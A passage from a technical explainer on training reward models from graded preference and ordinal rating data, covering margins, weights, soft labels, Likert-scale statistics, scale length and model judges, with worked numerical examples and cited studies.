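Suppose the true lead is the plain log-odds, 1.10, the worse response has reward 0, the reference model produces the two responses equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The reference model then scores 0.55 on the objective, and the optimal policy scores 0.69. A policy trained on rewards learned with a margin of 1 scores 0.66. With a margin of 3, the policy scores 0.49, lower than the reference model, even though the reward model ranks the responses correctly.

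That policy produces the better response 98% of the time, up from 50%, so a developer might reasonably be happy with it. It scores poorly on the objective because the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. Whether that matters depends on whether the penalty reflects real harm, such as lost variety or damage to other abilities, and on whether log-odds measure the value of an improvement, which comparison frequencies can't establish.

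Because $\beta$ is a single coefficient, adjusting it can correct a wrong unit but not uneven spacing. Raising $\beta$ to 3.36 would cancel the effect for the 75% pair, but the 60% pair would then behave as if its lead were 0.69 instead of 0.41, and the 90% pair as if its lead were 1.51 instead of 2.20.

Standardising rewards has the same limit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) shows that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation makes two reward models identical if one is a linear rescaling of the other. Standardising rewards of 2, 3 and 5 changes the gaps from 1 and 2 to 0.80 and 1.60, so the second gap is still twice the first.

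### When judges disagree about strength as well as direction

The losses differ most when the two sides use different labels. Suppose three judges call the first response "slightly better" and a fourth calls the second "significantly better". Each loss gives the first response a different lead:

| Loss | Lead of the first response | Change in policy odds at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.10 | × 3.0 |
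| Margins of 1 and 3 | 1.71 | × 5.5 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 0 | None |
| Weights of 1 and 10 | −1.20 | × 0.3 |
| Target probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.30 | × 1.4 |

With margins, a "significantly better" verdict on the losing side has almost no more effect than "slightly better", although it is meant to count for more. If the fourth judge had also said "slightly better", the lead would have been 1.78 instead of 1.71. When margins are zero or more, a minority can't overturn a majority of two to one or larger, whatever label it chooses.

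A weight of 3 makes the fourth judge count as much as the other three combined, and a weight of 10 reverses the ranking. Changing the numbers assigned to the labels can therefore change which response the reward model prefers, as well as by how much.

If every judgment of a pair has the same weight, the weight cancels and the best lead for that pair alone is still the log-odds. The weights matter when pairs share parameters. An extreme case is a reward model that can respond only to length. Suppose that in half the pairs, 75% of judges prefer the longer response and all judges use the label "slightly better", while in the other half, 75% prefer the shorter one and all use "much better". The unweighted loss gives length no reward. Weighting "slightly better" by 1 and "much better" by 3 gives the longer response a lead of −0.51, and raising the second weight to 10 makes it −0.87. A more flexible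 model could treat the two kinds of pair differently, if it had enough data to learn what separates them.

Weights also have an effect when all judgments favour one response. An infinite lead then minimises the loss, so the result depends on how far training gets. Once the lead $\Delta$ is large, the size of the gradient under a weight $w$ is about $w e^{-\Delta}$, the same as under a margin of $\log w$. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 then behave like margins of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, and weights of 10, 3 and 1 like margins of 2.30, 1.10 and 0.

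Soft labels keep the lead finite. When the judges are unanimous and $\beta = 1$, targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 multiply the policy's odds by 19, 5.7, 3 and 1.9. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports using these targets for the labels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better".

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ranked preference pairs by how much higher ten reward models scored the chosen response on average, then trained on the top tenth. With ordinary labels, which set an infinite target, the training loss quickly fell to about zero, and they concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. With soft labels, which set a finite target, the loss could not approach zero.

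Disagreement among judges shrinks a soft-label lead further. If 75% of judges call the first response "significantly better" and 25% say the same of the second, the model's best prediction is the average target, 0.725, which gives a lead of 0.97, slightly less than under the plain loss. This lead is correct if the average of the numerical labels equals the share of people who would prefer the first response, an assumption that *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) calls "wisdom of the crowd". The assumption gives the labels a definite spacing, so if it holds for one set of numbers, it will generally fail after a monotone relabelling.

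### Graded comparisons need not add up

Rewards are single numbers, so the gap between responses $a$ and $c$ must equal the gap between $a$ and $b$ plus the gap between $b$ and $c$. Labels don't have to add up this way. A judge may reasonably say that $a$ is slightly better than $b$, $b$ is slightly better than $c$, and $a$ is slightly better than $c$. If their latent qualities are 2, 1 and 0, and the judge uses "slightly better" for any difference up to 2.5, all three labels are correct.

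If a developer codes each "slightly better" as a distance of 1, the first two labels imply a gap of 2 between $a$ and $c$, but the third implies a gap of 1. Least squares then sets the two short gaps to 2/3 each and the long gap to 4/3. This fit misses every label by 1/3, so the judgments look noisy even though they are consistent.

A margin sets a minimum distance, while least squares treats the same number as an exact distance. If $a$ must lead $b$ by at least 1, and $b$ must lead $c$ by at least 1, then $a$ must lead $c$ by at least 2. A margin of 1 on the comparison of $a$ with $c$ does not limit that gap, and with no judgments in the other direction, the logistic loss keeps widening all three gaps.

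Soft labels with a target of 0.75 fall in between. Each label implies a gap of 1.10, but the best fit has short gaps of 0.76 and a long gap of 1.51. The model then predicts that 68% of judges would prefer $a$ to $b$ and 82% would prefer $a$ to $c$, although all three targets were 75%.

The numbers assigned to rating differences cannot always be exact gaps in reward. An experiment in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* assigns 3 to pairs of responses one quality level apart, such as "good" and "normal", and 10 to pairs of "good" and "bad" responses. If these numbers were reward gaps, the gap between "good" and "bad" would be 6, the sum of the two steps between them. The experiment uses the numbers as weights, so it does not contradict itself.

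### When order is enough

Some uses of a reward model's scores depend only on their order. The table shows which uses give the same result after a monotone relabelling of the final rewards.

| Use of the rewards | Same result? | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of $n$ responses to one prompt | Yes | Order |
| Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses | Yes | Order |
| Replacing each reward with its percentile among the reference model's responses | Yes | Order |
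| Stopping a search when another response promises too little gain | No | Size of the expected gain |
| KL-regularised training on the rewards | No | Gaps between responses |
| Comparing each response with the average of the others | No | Distance from the average |
| Averaging over prompts or judges | No | Gaps that offset one another |
| Adding rewards for several attributes | No | Gaps on one attribute relative to another |

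Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If there are no ties, the winner's average percentile among the model's possible responses is $n/(n+1)$, or 80% for $n = 4$, however the rewards are spaced. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) reports that only 6–40% of its reward values for a prompt were distinct on average, because they were stored in a low-precision number format. Ties can only lower the expected rank of the returned response, so squeezing rewards so close together that they round to the same number could do some harm even in best-of-$n$ sampling. The paper also studies rules that stop sampling early to save time, and some of these use reward values as well as ranks.

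Training can also be made to depend only on the order of the rewards. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-$n$, using only the share of the reference model's responses that each response beats. *InfAlign* (2024) converts rewards to a similar percentile scale, which stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the rewards. But a percentile scale has its own spacing. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts as much as moving from the 89th to the 99th, even if one step corrects a serious error and the other only improves the style.

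Correct order doesn't guarantee efficient training either. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) squeezed together the values of the reward they treated as ground truth, without changing how it ranked responses. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on the squeezed reward by policy gradient, a family of methods that makes sampled responses more or less likely according to their rewards. The ground-truth reward rose more slowly than it did with reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

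The cause was low reward variance. The squeezed reward barely separated the responses the policy was likely to produce. Razin and colleagues had put all the rewards on a common scale, so a difference in units does not explain the result. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$. But faster training does not prove that the spacing is better. Some imperfect reward models beat the ground truth in the first few epochs, but longer training on them could make true reward level off sooner or even fall.

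Many policy-gradient methods compare each response with others to the same prompt. Apple's method, for example, subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward. Leaving the KL penalty aside, rewards of 2, 3 and 5 give differences of −2, −0.5 and 2.5, so training makes the middle response less likely. Relabelling the rewards as 2, 4 and 5 keeps their order but changes the middle difference to 0.5, so training makes that response more likely.

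The distances between rewards also determine how far the policy moves on each prompt. With two equally likely responses and $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.11 from the reference model, while a gap of 3 produces 0.50. If the gap of 3 should have been 2, too much of the policy's movement occurs on that prompt.

Even best-of-$n$ can depend on the spacing when ratings are averaged over judges, because renumbering the rating levels can change which response has the higher mean. A reward model trained with squared error learns such averages, so renumbering the ratings before training can change which response best-of-$n$ picks, but renumbering the final rewards without changing their order does not. The median of an odd number of ratings would avoid this, because it is always one of the ratings the judges gave.

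Adding rewards for different attributes requires distances to be comparable between their scales. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* gives an example with two attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats the reference answer in 90% of comparisons on each attribute. Another beats it in 45% on the first attribute and 99% on the second. The log-odds sum to 4.39 for both responses, so training on the sum favours neither.

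The paper's alternative is to add the logarithms of the probabilities. This keeps the order on each attribute but makes a poor result on one harder to offset with an excellent result on the other. At $\beta = 1$, training with this sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the lopsided one by about 1.8. If the two judgments are independent for any given response, the sum is the log-probability that the response beats the reference on both attributes.

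## How badly can an analysis go wrong when ordinal ratings are treated as measurements?

Even comparing two averages, which is simpler than training a model, can go wrong when the averages come from ordinal ratings. Researchers have argued about this for decades, mostly over Likert items, which ask people to rate their agreement with a statement on a short scale.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) argue against averaging ordinal ratings in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They surveyed articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, a method such as the t-test that treats the ratings as interval measurements. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching notes, gives the number of articles as 68.

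Liddell and Kruschke showed that metric models can lead to three kinds of error. A false alarm is a reported difference between groups whose latent means are equal, and a miss is a failure to detect a real difference. In an inversion, the group with the higher latent mean gets the lower average rating. They found the same errors in tests of trends and in tests of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. They recommend the ordered-probit model, which assumes a normally distributed latent quality and estimates the thresholds between categories from the data.

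In a tutorial on ordinal models, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give three reasons why treating ordinal ratings as measurements can lead to errors. The steps between categories may be unequal, people may choose the ends of the scale so often that the ratings are far from normally distributed, or the latent quality may vary more in one group than in the other. They consider unequal steps the most important cause, but unequal variation can reverse a ranking even when every step is the same size.

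### A better response with a lower mean rating

Suppose judges rate responses from 1 to 5, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on the latent scale. Response A has latent quality with mean 4.6 and standard deviation 0.5, so judgments of it hardly vary. Response B has mean 5.0 and standard deviation 3, so judges disagree about it widely. For a latent mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean rating is

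$$5-\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Phi\!\left(\frac{k+0.5-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Each term in the sum is the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower. The formula gives A a mean rating of 4.57 and B a mean rating of 3.93, so the better response scores 0.63 lower.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 40.7% | 57.9% |
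| Response B | 12.2% | 8.1% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 56.6% |

The two responses get almost the same share of 5s, but far more of B's 5s come from judgments too high for the scale. If the scale continued past 5, a 5 would cover only judgments from 4.5 to 5.5. About 43% of the judgments of B are above 5.5, compared with 4% for A, and all of them are recorded as 5. Judgments below 0.5 are likewise raised to the lowest rating, but only 7% of B's are that low. The limits of the scale therefore reduce B's average rating overall.

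The key figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* traces all three errors to this combination of latent mean and spread. Two more responses, C and D, illustrate the others:

| Response | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Mean rating | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.57 | |
| B | 5.0 | 3 | 3.93 | Inversion |
| C | 4.6 | 3 | 3.76 | False alarm |
| D | 7.0 | 3 | 4.58 | Miss |

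The relabelling test doesn't detect the inversion. At every level of the scale, A is at least as likely as B to get that rating or a higher one, so any set of increasing numbers gives A the higher mean. The inversion comes from quality differences that the scale didn't record.

Collecting more ratings makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 10 ratings of each response, the expected gap between the means is about 1.3 standard errors, and with 100 it is about 4. Averaging across items may not help either, because each item can have the same ceiling. Liddell and Kruschke report that averaging "does not solve or even ameliorate these problems", and that no metric analysis can reliably reveal the errors. Bürkner and Vuorre conclude that researchers often have to fit an ordinal model to find out whether the metric one was good enough, and can then use the ordinal results.

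### What this means for disputed responses

A bounded scale pulls the mean rating of a disputed response towards the middle, lowering the ratings of good responses and raising those of bad ones. For example, a response with latent mean 1.0 and standard deviation 3 gets a mean rating of 2.07, higher than the 1.43 for a response with latent mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.5.

A reward model trained by regression would score A 0.63 above B, and KL-regularised training with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the odds of A over B by 1.9. If the rewards were the latent means, the same training would multiply the odds of B over A by 1.5. A developer might prefer the less controversial response anyway, but here training favours it only because the rating scale is bounded.

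The result can also depend on whether judges compare A and B directly or rate them separately. If judges compared them directly, and each comparison used an independent draw of both latent qualities, B would win 55% of the time. If a developer instead paired independent pointwise ratings, A would have the higher rating in 38% of pairs and B in 24%, with ties in the rest. The plain Bradley-Terry loss would favour B when trained on the direct comparisons and A when trained on the converted ratings.

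This example treats disagreement as real variation in perceived quality. Some of the disagreement may instead come from judges using the scale differently, which requires a different correction.

### Two films in opposite order

Real ratings can produce the same conflict. Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) compares star ratings of two films. The t-test strongly favours one film and the ordered-probit model strongly favours the other. The ordered-probit model also predicts the share of ratings at each level much better.

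It is harder to say which film is better. A commenter on the post objected that the main difference between the films was that the one the ordered-probit model ranked lower had fewer 1s and more 4s. Kruschke replied that the consistency of reactions is informative about a film's quality, as well as the latent mean. The reviewers had also chosen which films to rate, so they were not a random sample of viewers.

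When a film gets many 1s and many 5s, the model fits a wide normal distribution, with much of it far above the top threshold. But the ratings don't show how far above the threshold each 5 lies. Perhaps most of those viewers thought the film only just deserved 5 stars. The distances come from the assumed normal curve, and a good fit to the observed share of each rating doesn't show that they are correct.

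In a simulation, the researcher chooses the latent means and therefore knows that an inversion is an error. The true means are unknown for real ratings, so a conflict between the two models shows only that the ranking depends on the assumptions.

### Evidence from language generation and computing

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied how often human evaluations of generated text miss real differences. They fitted ordered-probit models to several datasets of human ratings, then used the estimated thresholds and variation to simulate experiments. Each experiment compared two systems using 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and either 3 or 10 ratings per text. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance.

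They simulated each design 100 times and analysed the results with both an ordinal and a linear model. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect the difference, especially when the difference was small and ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

In the real datasets, 9 of the 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than three-quarters of the average distance between thresholds. With 100 texts and three ratings of each, researchers would need the ordinal model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, unless the ratings varied unusually little. Small differences between systems are common in model development, so the loss of power matters. But the simulated ratings came from an ordered-probit model, the same kind the ordinal analysis assumes, so the size of its advantage could differ on real ratings.

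Researchers in human-computer interaction also treat many ratings as measurements. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) examined 94 papers from the field's main conference in 2024. Of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data, 319 assumed interval measurements. Nearly half of these were non-parametric tests, which researchers often choose because they think such tests avoid the assumption. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences, so renumbering the levels can change its result even if their order stays the same.

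Syiem and Velloso also reanalysed two studies. The first compared four ways of learning to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, and its original analysis found no significant differences in workload. The ordinal models showed two differences, both between people who learned by doing the task and people who watched an avatar resembling themselves. The watchers' reported physical demand was 0.68 latent standard deviations lower, and their reported stress was 0.60 higher.

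These results are weak evidence that the original conclusion was wrong. The reanalysis made 27 comparisons (three conditions against a reference condition on nine workload scales), and one or two would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. The original analysis compared all four conditions together, so the two analyses tested slightly different hypotheses. For physical demand, Syiem and Velloso themselves describe the disagreement between the models as minor, and a rank-based test of the same two groups found no significant difference.

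The second reanalysis concerned exercise videos on a screen whose height could change. People reported more physical demand when they adjusted the height by hand than when the system did it automatically. The original study analysed weighted scores but the reanalysis used raw ratings, so this example doesn't show whether the ordinal model changed the conclusion.

### The case for treating ratings as numbers

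Many researchers think the danger is overstated. Sullivan and Artino (2013), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, endorse a review in which Geoff Norman, a specialist in medical education, used real and simulated data to defend parametric tests such as the t-test. *Talking body*, a study of how people perceive artificial agents, quotes Norman's 2010 conclusion that such tests are safe for Likert data even with small samples, unequal variances and non-normal distributions.

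Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, distinguish a single Likert item from a Likert scale, which sums the answers to several related items. They argue that the sum behaves like an interval measurement, particularly when the scale has at least eight items, but that researchers should only very rarely analyse a single item. They also cite simulations in which the F-test, which compares group means, held up well when its assumptions were violated, although extremely unequal variances biased it.

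Some data from real surveys support the view that treating ordinal ratings as measurements does little harm. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* found that both kinds of test led to the same conclusions in practically all cases, and suggests that large samples and similar distributions may explain the agreement. *Development of the SWB-HL*, which describes a well-being questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, compared metric and ordered-probit estimates of the means of 18 items and found a correlation of 0.92.

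But agreement between parametric and non-parametric tests doesn't rule out an inversion. Given enough ratings, a t-test and a rank test would both put response A above response B, because A's ratings are higher. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* reports that, according to more recent research, the early robustness studies underestimated how far real data depart from normality and equal variance.

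The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A test is robust if it rarely reports a difference between groups whose ratings have equal means. The mean ratings of A and C do differ, so a t-test that detects the difference is working properly, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that latent quality differs. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) similarly separates concerns about measurement from the statistical assumptions of a test, and advises researchers to examine those assumptions instead of following Stevens's list of permitted statistics.

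Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, think that the debate over parametric tests misses a more basic issue. They argue that two averages can be meaningfully compared only if one distribution of ratings dominates the other, meaning it has at least as large a share of ratings at or above every level. Dominance is also the condition under which no relabelling of the ratings that preserves their order can reverse the order of the averages.

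Their clearest example comes from a survey of more than 11,000 Americans in March 2020. Respondents rated how well Donald Trump and their state officials were responding to the coronavirus:

| Rated person or group | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 32% | 19% | 25% | 24% |
| State officials | 8% | 22% | 49% | 21% |

Neither distribution dominates the other, because Trump received more of both the lowest and the highest ratings than state officials did. Coding the ratings from 1 to 4 gives state officials the higher mean, 2.83 against Trump's 2.41. If the other codes stay at 1, 2 and 3, Trump's mean is higher only when "excellent" is coded as more than 18. A lack of dominance therefore shows that some spacing of the codes would reverse the order of the means, but that spacing may be implausible.

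Splitting the respondents by party explained most of the pattern. Among Republicans, 47% rated Trump "excellent", compared with 4% of Democrats, while 21% of each party gave state officials that rating. Trump's distribution of ratings dominated the state officials' among Republicans, and the reverse was true among Democrats. When a response divides judges, its average rating can hide the same kind of split.

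Dominance ensures only that renumbering the recorded levels, while keeping their order, can't reverse a comparison of mean ratings. In the earlier example, A's ratings dominate B's, so the comparison meets this condition, but it still puts the latent means in the wrong order.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have had the same argument about happiness surveys, which ask people to rate themselves on a short scale, such as from "very unhappy" to "very happy". Researchers then compare the average answers of groups, such as rich and poor people. Bond and Lang (2019) showed that changing the numbers assigned to the scale, while keeping their order, can reverse which group ranks as happier.

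The difficulty applies to the latent scale as well as to the numbers on the questionnaire. In the example of A and B, write $h$ for latent quality and replace it with $-e^{-ch}$, where $c$ is positive. Every higher quality remains higher, but steps near the bottom now count for more than steps near the top. For a normal distribution, the new mean is

$$-\exp\!\left(-c\mu+\frac{c^2\sigma^2}{2}\right).$$

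A overtakes B once $c$ exceeds about 0.09. At $c = 0.1$, the step from 1 to 2 counts only 1.35 times as much as the step from 4 to 5, which is a reasonable view of quality. The original inversion was therefore an error only if equal distances on the latent scale have equal value. An ordered-probit model can estimate the latent means, but it can't establish that equal distances have equal value. If A and B had the same latent standard deviation, B's distribution would dominate A's, and no increasing transformation could reverse their order.

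In a letter published as *Skepticism about a published claim regarding income inequality and happiness* (2014), Frank de Libero reported that treating the answers as ordinal, with attention to robustness, led to conclusions contrary to those of a 2011 psychology paper.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022) reply that the numbers people give for their feelings predict their behaviour well, which is good evidence that the numbers mean something. It doesn't establish a unique spacing between the points, because a renumbered scale can predict the same behaviour equally well if the formula linking answers to behaviour changes with it. If the probability of an action rises by the same amount with each point, the original numbers are convenient for predicting that action, but they may not be the right ones for weighing one person's gain in happiness against another's loss.

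### Which defences apply to a training loss?

A moderate distortion of the means often leaves the conclusion of a statistical test unchanged. This robustness offers little reassurance about training on mean ratings, which also uses the sizes of the gaps between them. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2023), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, point out that averages of Likert ratings can preserve the order of items while distorting their relative distances.

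The defence of long Likert scales doesn't cover typical preference data either. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone learns from a single item, a practice Carifio and Perla say should be rare. Asking three annotators the same question still gives only one item. HelpSteer2's five attributes are fewer than the suggested eight items, and two of them, complexity and verbosity, needn't rise with helpfulness. The defence would apply better if a developer scored each response on many related criteria and added up the results, although Liddell and Kruschke would still dispute it.

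Kaiser and Oswald's argument is more useful, because a developer can run a similar check. If rating differences predict which responses people choose in new comparisons, and how often, the ratings contain useful information. The developer can also check whether a one-point gap predicts the same share of choices at the bottom of the scale as at the top. In HelpSteer2, score differences correlate strongly with graded comparisons, which is encouraging, but the correlation is little evidence of how the relationship varies along the scale.

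Such a check covers only the responses in the test data. Training then shifts the model towards highly rated responses, where the same improvement in quality raises the rating less. Suppose every response has a latent standard deviation of 1 and the thresholds are again 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Raising latent quality from 3 to 4 increases the mean rating by 0.93, close to a full point, so treating ratings as measurements works well there. Raising it from 5 to 6 increases the mean rating by only 0.31. With mean ratings as rewards and $\beta = 1$, the first improvement multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.5 and the second by 1.4.

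## What changes when the scale has more or fewer points?

The limits of a scale distort the ratings of very good and very bad responses, and rounding distorts the ratings in between. For example, a judge using a five-point scale has to report a quality of 3.4 as a 3. Developers can reduce rounding error by giving judges more levels, but this doesn't make the steps between levels equal, and judges may not use the levels consistently if there are too many.

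### How rounding creates false margins

Suppose a judge perceives quality exactly and rounds it to the nearest whole number. Two responses with latent qualities of 3.4 and 2.6 both get a 3, so they tie. Two others with qualities of 3.6 and 3.4 get a 4 and a 3, although they are much closer in quality than the first pair. The last two columns show how KL-regularised training with $\beta = 1$ would change the odds of the better response, first with the latent qualities as rewards and then with the ratings.

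| Latent qualities | Difference | Ratings | Rating difference | Odds from qualities | Odds from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 and 2.6 | 0.8 | 3 and 3 | 0 | × 2.2 | No change |
| 3.6 and 3.4 | 0.2 | 4 and 3 | 1 | × 1.2 | × 2.7 |

A loss that uses the score difference as a margin has the same problem. A developer who builds preference pairs from the ratings has no chosen response for the tied pair and would have to drop it, so the larger difference has no effect on training. The other pair gets a margin of 1, which raises its push at equal rewards from 0.50 to 0.73. Its loss doesn't fall to the value it would have at equal rewards without a margin until the reward lead reaches 1, five times the difference in latent quality. If the developer also has a direct comparison of the tied pair, that pair can stay in training with a margin of 0, but its initial push is still weaker than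 that of the pair with the smaller difference.

Across many pairs, these errors can cancel. If qualities fall at random positions between the thresholds, two responses 0.2 apart land on opposite sides of a threshold a fifth of the time. Their ratings differ by 1 in those cases and by 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct 0.2. Dropping ties removes the zeros, so every remaining pair has a rating difference of 1, whether the responses are 0.2 or 0.8 apart. The size of the quality difference then affects only how many pairs remain.

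Disagreement between judges can also reduce rounding error. If perceived quality varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 0.5, many whole-number ratings average 3.60 for a response of quality 3.6, 3.40 for 3.4 and 2.60 for 2.6. For the first two responses, judges split between 3 and 4 in nearly the proportions needed to produce those averages. But a developer has to keep the fractions, because rounding the averages to whole numbers puts 3.4 and 3.6 a full point apart again. HelpSteer2-Preference rounds the average of its three closest annotations to a whole number.

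A finer scale reduces rounding error even with one judge, provided the judge can tell neighbouring points apart. Rounding two ratings can misstate the difference between them by up to one step, which is a quarter of the range on a five-point scale, a ninth on a ten-point scale and a hundredth on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Where the gain from extra points levels off

Psychologists have studied how many points people can use. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. They also rated the place overall from 0 to 100, and 129 of them repeated the questionnaire within three weeks.

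| Points on the scale | Test-retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating | Discrimination (*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 20.8 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 23.7 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 22.3 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 23.4 |

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores on the two occasions. The discrimination column compares the third of respondents who gave the highest overall ratings with the third who gave the lowest, and a larger *t* means the scale separated them more clearly.

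Scales with two, three or four points did worst, and most of the improvement came by about seven points. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points and think the popularity of five-point scales is less justified. But their evidence against five points is weak, because the five-point scale did not differ significantly from any longer scale on any of the three measures in the table.

In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) simulated samples of 50 to 500 people answering 30 questions with two to nine options each. Reliability and validity improved as options were added, but hardly at all beyond seven, and they concluded that the best number was between four and seven. A reward model usually learns from one question per response instead of 30, so rounding errors have less chance to cancel out.

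Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated both single ratings and averages of three ratings. When the error in a person's judgment did not depend on the number of categories, the gains from adding categories levelled off between 5 and 10, and adding more did no harm. When the error grew with the number of categories, the best number was 7, 5 or 4, depending on how fast the error grew. In the most severe case, the standard deviation of the error at 20 categories was twice that of the latent quality.

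The case against long scales depends on how much harder they are to use. In *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?*, Lewis and Sauro doubt that people have much trouble with a long numeric scale if only its ends have verbal labels. They cite the psychometrician Jum Nunnally's argument that adding points increases random error but increases variation from real differences faster, so reliability still rises. They know of no evidence that it falls. Preston and Colman's results are some evidence that it can, since test-retest reliability was significantly lower at 101 points than at eight or nine. But people circled a printed number on the shorter scales and wrote one down on the 101-point scale, so the change of format may explain the drop.

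### Reliable scores can still have unequal steps

These studies measure how consistent scores are and how well they agree with other scores, but none tests whether a step has the same value everywhere on the scale. The simulation by Sun and colleagues could not test this because they spaced the thresholds evenly by design. Their main measure was also a rank correlation, which for a single rating stays the same under any monotone relabelling.

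A judge can be perfectly reliable and still use unequal steps. Suppose a judge perceives quality on a scale from 0 to 1 without error and reports 100 times its square root. Responses with qualities of 0.04, 0.36 and 1 then get scores of 20, 60 and 100. Both score gaps are 40 points, but the second gap in quality is twice as large as the first.

This judge would give the same scores every time, so test-retest reliability would be perfect. If the responses' qualities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ordinary correlation between score and quality would be 0.98. Yet a one-point difference near the top of the scale would represent five times as much quality as a one-point difference near 20. Letting the judge use decimals would remove the remaining rounding error but would not change the curve relating scores to quality.

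Comparing ratings from scales of different lengths partly tests whether the steps on those scales are equal. If they are, a linear rescaling should convert the ratings on one scale into those on the other, apart from rounding and random error. In *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, Dawes (2008) had interviewers ask three groups of people eight questions by telephone. The first group, of 300 people, answered on a five-point scale, the second, of 250, on a seven-point scale, and the third, of 185, on a ten-point scale. After the ratings were rescaled to a score out of ten, the five- and seven-point ratings had the same mean, while the ten-point ratings averaged 0.3 lower. The spread and shape of the ratings hardly differed.

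The matching means support combining old and new surveys, but they don't show that the steps on the scale are equal. The judge who reports square roots would also give matching means on two fine scales, because the same curve would affect both. The 0.3 difference would cancel in a loss that compares two responses rated on the same scale, but in a regression that pooled five-point and ten-point ratings, it would appear as a difference in quality.

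People also don't necessarily use the extra points on a longer scale. Lewis and Sauro report that respondents in Dawes's study used an average of 2.9 different points on the five-point scale, 3.6 on the seven-point scale and 4.0 on the ten-point scale. Doubling the number of points from five to ten therefore added only about one to the average number used. Lewis and Sauro rightly warn against reading this as proof of confusion, since someone answering eight questions can use at most eight points of any scale. Still, a ten-point scale may be much coarser in practice than it looks, especially with model judges, whose scores often cluster near the top.

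### Numeric range and model judges

Most research on scale length has studied people, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100.

The researchers compared the average human score for each item with the average model score, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC equals 1 when the two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher or more spread out than the other.

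| Benchmark | What judges score | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | Similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Answers to open-ended questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

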